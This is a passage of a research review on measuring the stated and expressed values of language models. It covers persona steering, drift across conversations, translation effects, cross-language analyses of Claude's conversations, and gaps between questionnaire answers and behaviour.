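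Moore and colleagues tried a much weaker form of steering. They added the name of a Schwartz value, such as "universalism", to items from a 21-item version of the PVQ and checked which names changed the answers most. If models were steerable in this way, the value that an item measures should have the largest effect, but unrelated values had a larger one. This doesn't contradict the high score for GPT-3.5, because Moore and colleagues added only a single word, with no instruction for how to use it, whereas the controllability prompts described a person who held the values.

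Playing a member of a particular culture is harder, because the prompt names only the group and the model has to supply the values. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models, and found that even with optimized prompts, the models gave erratic answers unlike those of people.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 WVS questions in 13 combinations of country and language. One prompt mentioned that the user came from the country, another told the model to answer as a person from there, and a third asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The first number in each cell below is how far the answers moved from those the model gave to a plain prompt in English. The second is how much closer they came to the real survey answers. Both are distances on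 a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | User is from the country | Model plays a person from there | Model predicts that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

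Most of the movement did not bring the models' answers closer to the population's. When GPT-5.4 played a person from the country, it closed only about 9% of its initial distance from the survey answers, compared with about 21% when it predicted that person's answer. GPT-5.4 evidently has some information about national opinion that it does not use when it plays a role. The improvement was greatest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy.

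The design may make the models look worse than they are. The 21,008 responses include only one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model, and a single answer can't match a divided population. Some of the movement from the baseline may also be sampling noise or an effect of language, since the baseline was in English and the country prompts were in the local language.

The effect of steering can also fade during a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations in which an assistant and a simulated user promoted either the same value or opposing ones, such as universalism and power. They tested Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models, and tracked the values with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Without steering, the assistants generally favoured universalism over power and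 self-direction over security. When the assistant and the user promoted opposing values, the one the assistant already favoured usually prevailed, and steering that worked in the first few turns often faded or reversed.

This resembles the return of Mixtral's characters to a neutral profile, but the conversations were about the values in question, so some change in response to the user may be reasonable. The probe also measures something different from stated values, because it can pick up information that never appears in the model's answers. Its scores correlated at only about 0.65 with the value labels in its training data.

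### Newer experiments with personas

Two recent studies report much greater stability than the 2024 persona scores showed, but neither repeats the test that produced those scores. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play 100 personas and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire has 30 items, rated from 0 to 5, on concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority. Each model answered every item ten times per persona, at a low temperature.

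The researchers calculated each model's robustness and susceptibility. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers, so it is high when the same persona keeps giving the same rating. Susceptibility is the average standard deviation between the personas' mean ratings, so it is high when different personas answer differently. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 33-fold difference. Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04.

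Taking the inverse exaggerates the first gap. The average noise was about 0.009 scale points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 for DeepSeek V3. Even DeepSeek's noise was less than half the spread between its personas (0.70), so all the models distinguished the personas fairly well.

Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), while size made no systematic difference. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, when developers shape the behavior of a model that has already learned from general text. That is plausible, but companies also differ in their training data and in how they run their models, and a comparison between families can't separate these causes. More importantly, the prompt was identical each time and no conversation came before it, so robustness here means that answers varied little from random sampling.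 A very robust model could still answer differently after a chat about jokes.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, used long series of conversations. They built about 1,200 personas from World Values Survey (WVS) respondents, giving each demographic details, a communication style and a position on two value dimensions: traditional versus secular, and survival (security comes first) versus self-expression. The personas debated topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age in about 3,900 conversations. After each conversation, the model wrote a summary for the persona to carry into the next. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged which values each persona expressed.

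Under the stricter of two scoring rules, only 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model. Several features of the method make low figures more likely. Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its complete history, which included those two and averaged about six, so the two sides shared roughly a third of the material. The summaries also estimated how each debate had affected the persona's values, which repeatedly reminded the model of those values. Mixtral's characters had no such reminder.

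Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. For 48% of the texts, their ratings disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value. Atif and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Flash as their judge because it agreed with human evaluators better than GPT-5.2 did, and they treat their percentages as approximate.

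Most personas also did not express their assigned values to begin with, so the low drift matters less than it seems. Under the strict rule, 44.2% of personas expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations with GPT-4o, 44.6% with Gemini and 32.1% with Gemma. Personas with moderate positions often came across as traditional and focused on survival, and the share of personas in that category rose from 10.3% at assignment to 18.4% with GPT-4o and 39.2% with Gemma. Some rare combinations of values also became more common, so the personas were not all converging on one profile, unlike Mixtral's characters.

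In a test with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and kept only the assigned values. The share of personas that expressed those values rose to 71% for GPT-4o. When the demographic details were included, the model may have based its answers on what a person of that age, religion and occupation would be likely to believe, even though the prompt already specified the persona's values.

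## Translated surveys and values in real conversations

A user who switches from English to Hindi, unlike one who assigns a persona, has not asked for different answers. If the answers change anyway, the translation may be asking a slightly different question. The model may also be weaker in Hindi because it saw less of it in training, and so misread the question or answer erratically. Or it may state different values in Hindi because the Hindi text it learned from expresses different ones. Only in this last case has the language itself changed the model's stated values.

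Even official translations can change the question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which put 63 WVS and VSM items to ten models in 11 languages, cites a WVS item on "having casual sex". The German version asks about "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", and the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. A model with one consistent view of sexual morality could reasonably give three different answers. Missing answers also make languages harder to compare. When the prompt asked for a human perspective, GPT-4 gave a valid answer 92% of the time in Japanese but only 36% in Farsi, so its overall scores in the two languages would be based partly on different questions.

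One way to check for translation effects is to translate the questionnaire twice. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French, using the official translations and then independent machine translations. The broad differences between languages appeared with both, so the official wording can't fully explain them. But the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording and on which political questionnaire they used. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five swapped places on an axis when the test moved from English to Spanish or French, though some of those models were close together to begin with.

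### The same questions in eight languages

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) avoided machine translation by using questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey that translators had already prepared for human respondents in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They gave 10 questions to more than 30 open-weight models, then 14 more to the seven most consistent ones. For each question, they combined all 120 orders of the five possible answers with two kinds of answer label and three ways of ending the prompt, which makes 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages.

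Larger fine-tuned models were generally more consistent. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer to an average of 59% of the prompts for each question, compared with 20% for random guessing. The figure rises to 77% if "agree strongly" and "agree" count as one answer and the two disagree options count as another. The base version of this model scored 28% on the first ten questions.

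To find out how much of the remaining variation came from language, Labat and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the language L and the response R:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the entropy of the responses, or the uncertainty in the answer measured in bits, and H(R | L) is the uncertainty left once we know the language. Suppose a model agrees with a statement under every prompt in four languages and disagrees under every prompt in the other four. Its answer has one bit of uncertainty before we know the language and none after, so the mutual information is 1. If it agrees under half the prompts in every language, the uncertainty is still one bit, but knowing the language doesn't reduce it, so the mutual information is 0.

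For the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, knowing the language of the prompt removed 0.187 of the 1.49 bits of uncertainty about the answer, or about 13%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it removed about 20%. Knowing the order of the options removed similar amounts, but Labat and colleagues consider language the stronger influence, because order has 120 settings and language has eight, and a variable with more settings will look more informative. Most of the uncertainty remained after accounting for any one of these changes. Since the method gives exactly one answer to each prompt, the rest must come from combinations of changes, such as an order of options that matters in Czech but not in French.

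In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, language removed only 0.015 bits, while option order removed 0.93. The small effect of language therefore reflects position bias more than stable values.

The effect of language also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On "When jobs are scarce, men have more right to a job than women", the most common answer was disagreement for all seven models in all eight languages. The models also agreed almost everywhere that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. But their answers to "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time" varied by language. Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over agreement, neutrality and disagreement. On average across the seven models, knowing the language removed 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the answer, which is still less than a third of the total. The most language-sensitive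 statement was "To fully develop your talents, you need to have a job".

Labat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may explain this pattern. Developers train models to avoid discriminatory statements, which could produce the same answer on women's jobs in any language, but nobody has trained them to take a position on leisure. This explanation is plausible but untested. Mutual information also can't separate a difference in values from a difference in ability, because it rises if a model is decisive in English and erratic in Czech. In addition, five of the 24 questions name a country or nationality, which changes with the language. The British version, for example, asks whether employers should prefer British people to immigrants.

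These results are compatible with Moore and colleagues' finding that models answer fairly consistently across translations, and with a still stronger result for the PVQ. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models the questionnaire in English and in a validated Chinese translation. Each model's two profiles had a correlation between 0.954 and 0.991. But each profile averages several items per value over many runs, so language effects on single items can cancel out. Two languages are also a much smaller test than eight.

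*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested whether prompting a model in a language brings its answers closer to the values of that language's speakers, and compared this with naming a country. Some prompts were in the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human", some were in English and asked for, say, a Turkish person's perspective, and some did both. Naming the country brought the answers closer to those of its population than using its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. Under every kind of prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The prompt language did change the answers, but mostly not toward the values of the people who speak it.

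### What Claude expresses to its users

Survey questions are a small part of what people ask chatbots. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The values Claude expressed in them are not stated values in the strict sense, because nobody asked Claude what it valued.

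The researchers started with 3,307 values from earlier work and grouped them into 339. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in each conversation. Values that tend to appear together, such as warmth and encouragement, carry overlapping information, so the researchers could compress the labels into four axes:

| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
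| Deference and caution | accommodating the user's wishes | guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth and rigor | positivity and encouragement | accuracy and precision |
| Depth and brevity | nuance and explanation | doing only what the user asked |
| Candor and execution | openness about uncertainty | a polished, confident result |

Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often joked and affirmed people's ideas. It leaned most towards rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Its values varied most between languages on this axis from warmth to rigor and on the one from candor to execution. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

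The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, because differences in these could make a simple comparison of languages misleading. Claude might be warmer in Hindi than in Russian because of the subject, for example, if Hindi speakers more often asked for help with a family quarrel and Russian speakers with an essay. It might also only be matching its users' tone if Hindi speakers wrote more warmly.

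These controls can't remove every difference, because nobody assigned users to languages at random. Someone in India who writes to Claude in Hindi may differ from someone who writes in English in age or profession, which Anthropic lists as possible influences on Claude's values. The labels are another weakness, because a Claude model judged both Claude's values and the users', and it may not apply "warmth" in the same way in every language. Polite language was one marker of warmth in Claude's Hindi and Arabic replies, but it may be partly a convention of those languages. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so two replies could score the same on all four and still differ in most of the values they contain.

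Anthropic isn't sure how much of the variation is desirable. Languages have different conversational norms, and Claude may be following them. Or training may work better in languages with more data, in which case Claude behaves less as Anthropic intended for people who use other languages. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have, does not specify how those values should vary by language.

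An experiment can remove the differences between users by sending the same request in several languages. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, and used two language models to rate the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When the user named a country in both versions, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. The effects are small, and the two raters agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). Neither shift would quite remain significant after a standard correction for testing three models (p = 0.017 and 0.034). Still, the shifts went in opposite directions, which is a reason not to expect language to affect all models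 in the same way.

### Do questionnaire answers predict anything else?

A model's PVQ profile could stay the same across every rewording and translation and still be useless as a guide to the model's ordinary replies. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the two in eight open-weight models, using 104 real queries sent to chatbots or posted on advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people with high benevolence scores tended to identify with it.

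Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to each reply, then ranked the ten values by the average probability of the replies expressing them. The rankings from two versions of the PVQ, with 40 and 21 items, had an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the rankings from the 40-item PVQ and the replies was only 0.31, and ranged from −0.08 to 0.72 across models.

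Personas showed a similar gap. When the prompt told a model to be, for instance, elderly or right-wing, its PVQ answers generally shifted the way that group differs from others in a European survey. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means exactly the same direction, was 0.60 for the PVQ answers and −0.03 for the replies. A questionnaire can therefore make a persona look much more faithful than it is in conversation.

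One reason may be that questionnaire items make it obvious which value they measure. The models could usually identify the value behind a PVQ item but almost never the value behind a reply, so they may be basing their PVQ answers on the value they recognise. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the values less obvious, answers to items on the same value became less consistent in five of the eight models. This result is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.078).

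The low correlation may also come from the way the study scored replies. Long replies are less probable than short ones whatever they express, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for length. A more serious problem is that replies expressing the same value did not receive similar probabilities, so the profiles may be mostly noise, which alone would keep the correlation low. People's ratings of these replies did group by value, which confirms that the replies express different values but not that their probabilities measure a model's values.

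Huang and colleagues used models' choices instead of probabilities. For each of 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, two models wrote actions that each expressed a different Schwartz value. Ten models then answered 15,000 questions by picking from four of these actions. In one question, a parent is upset that their ex plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting about their agreement and focusing on the child's enjoyment.

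Both measures were fairly stable across five wordings of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 9.3% of the mean for PVQ scores and 2.5% for how often models chose each value. But a model's PVQ profile correlated with its choices at only 0.32 on average. Kovač and colleagues also found a weak link between benevolence scores and donations in role-playing models.

The correlation for the 47 participants in the United States was little better, at 0.41, so a gap between questionnaire answers and choices does not by itself show that models are less coherent than people. The gap may not even reflect a difference in values. The models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and with the participants' average choices at 0.99, which could happen if some actions were simply better advice. Many people would propose a meeting about the child whether they cared most about benevolence,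 security or tradition.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect how well a model works. They used Mazeika's method to fit a ranking of outcomes, such as lives saved in various countries, for each of seven models. The rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, so the preferences were very stable within that format.

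The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which. If the preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

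| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the figure refers to | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | high-ranked | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort or none | with the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | harmful | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The appeal for effort rules out the simplest explanations, that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. The effect of harmful outcomes also shows that the models weren't simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund.

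Many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, since they also involved saving lives, so there might have been little reason to write worse for them. But Zhou and Ackerman found that the writing was no better for high-ranked outcomes than when no outcome was offered. A conscientious assistant might also write equally well for every cause, even if it preferred some to others. The fitted preferences could then still matter in tasks that require choosing between outcomes, such as advising a donor on where to give, which this experiment did not test.
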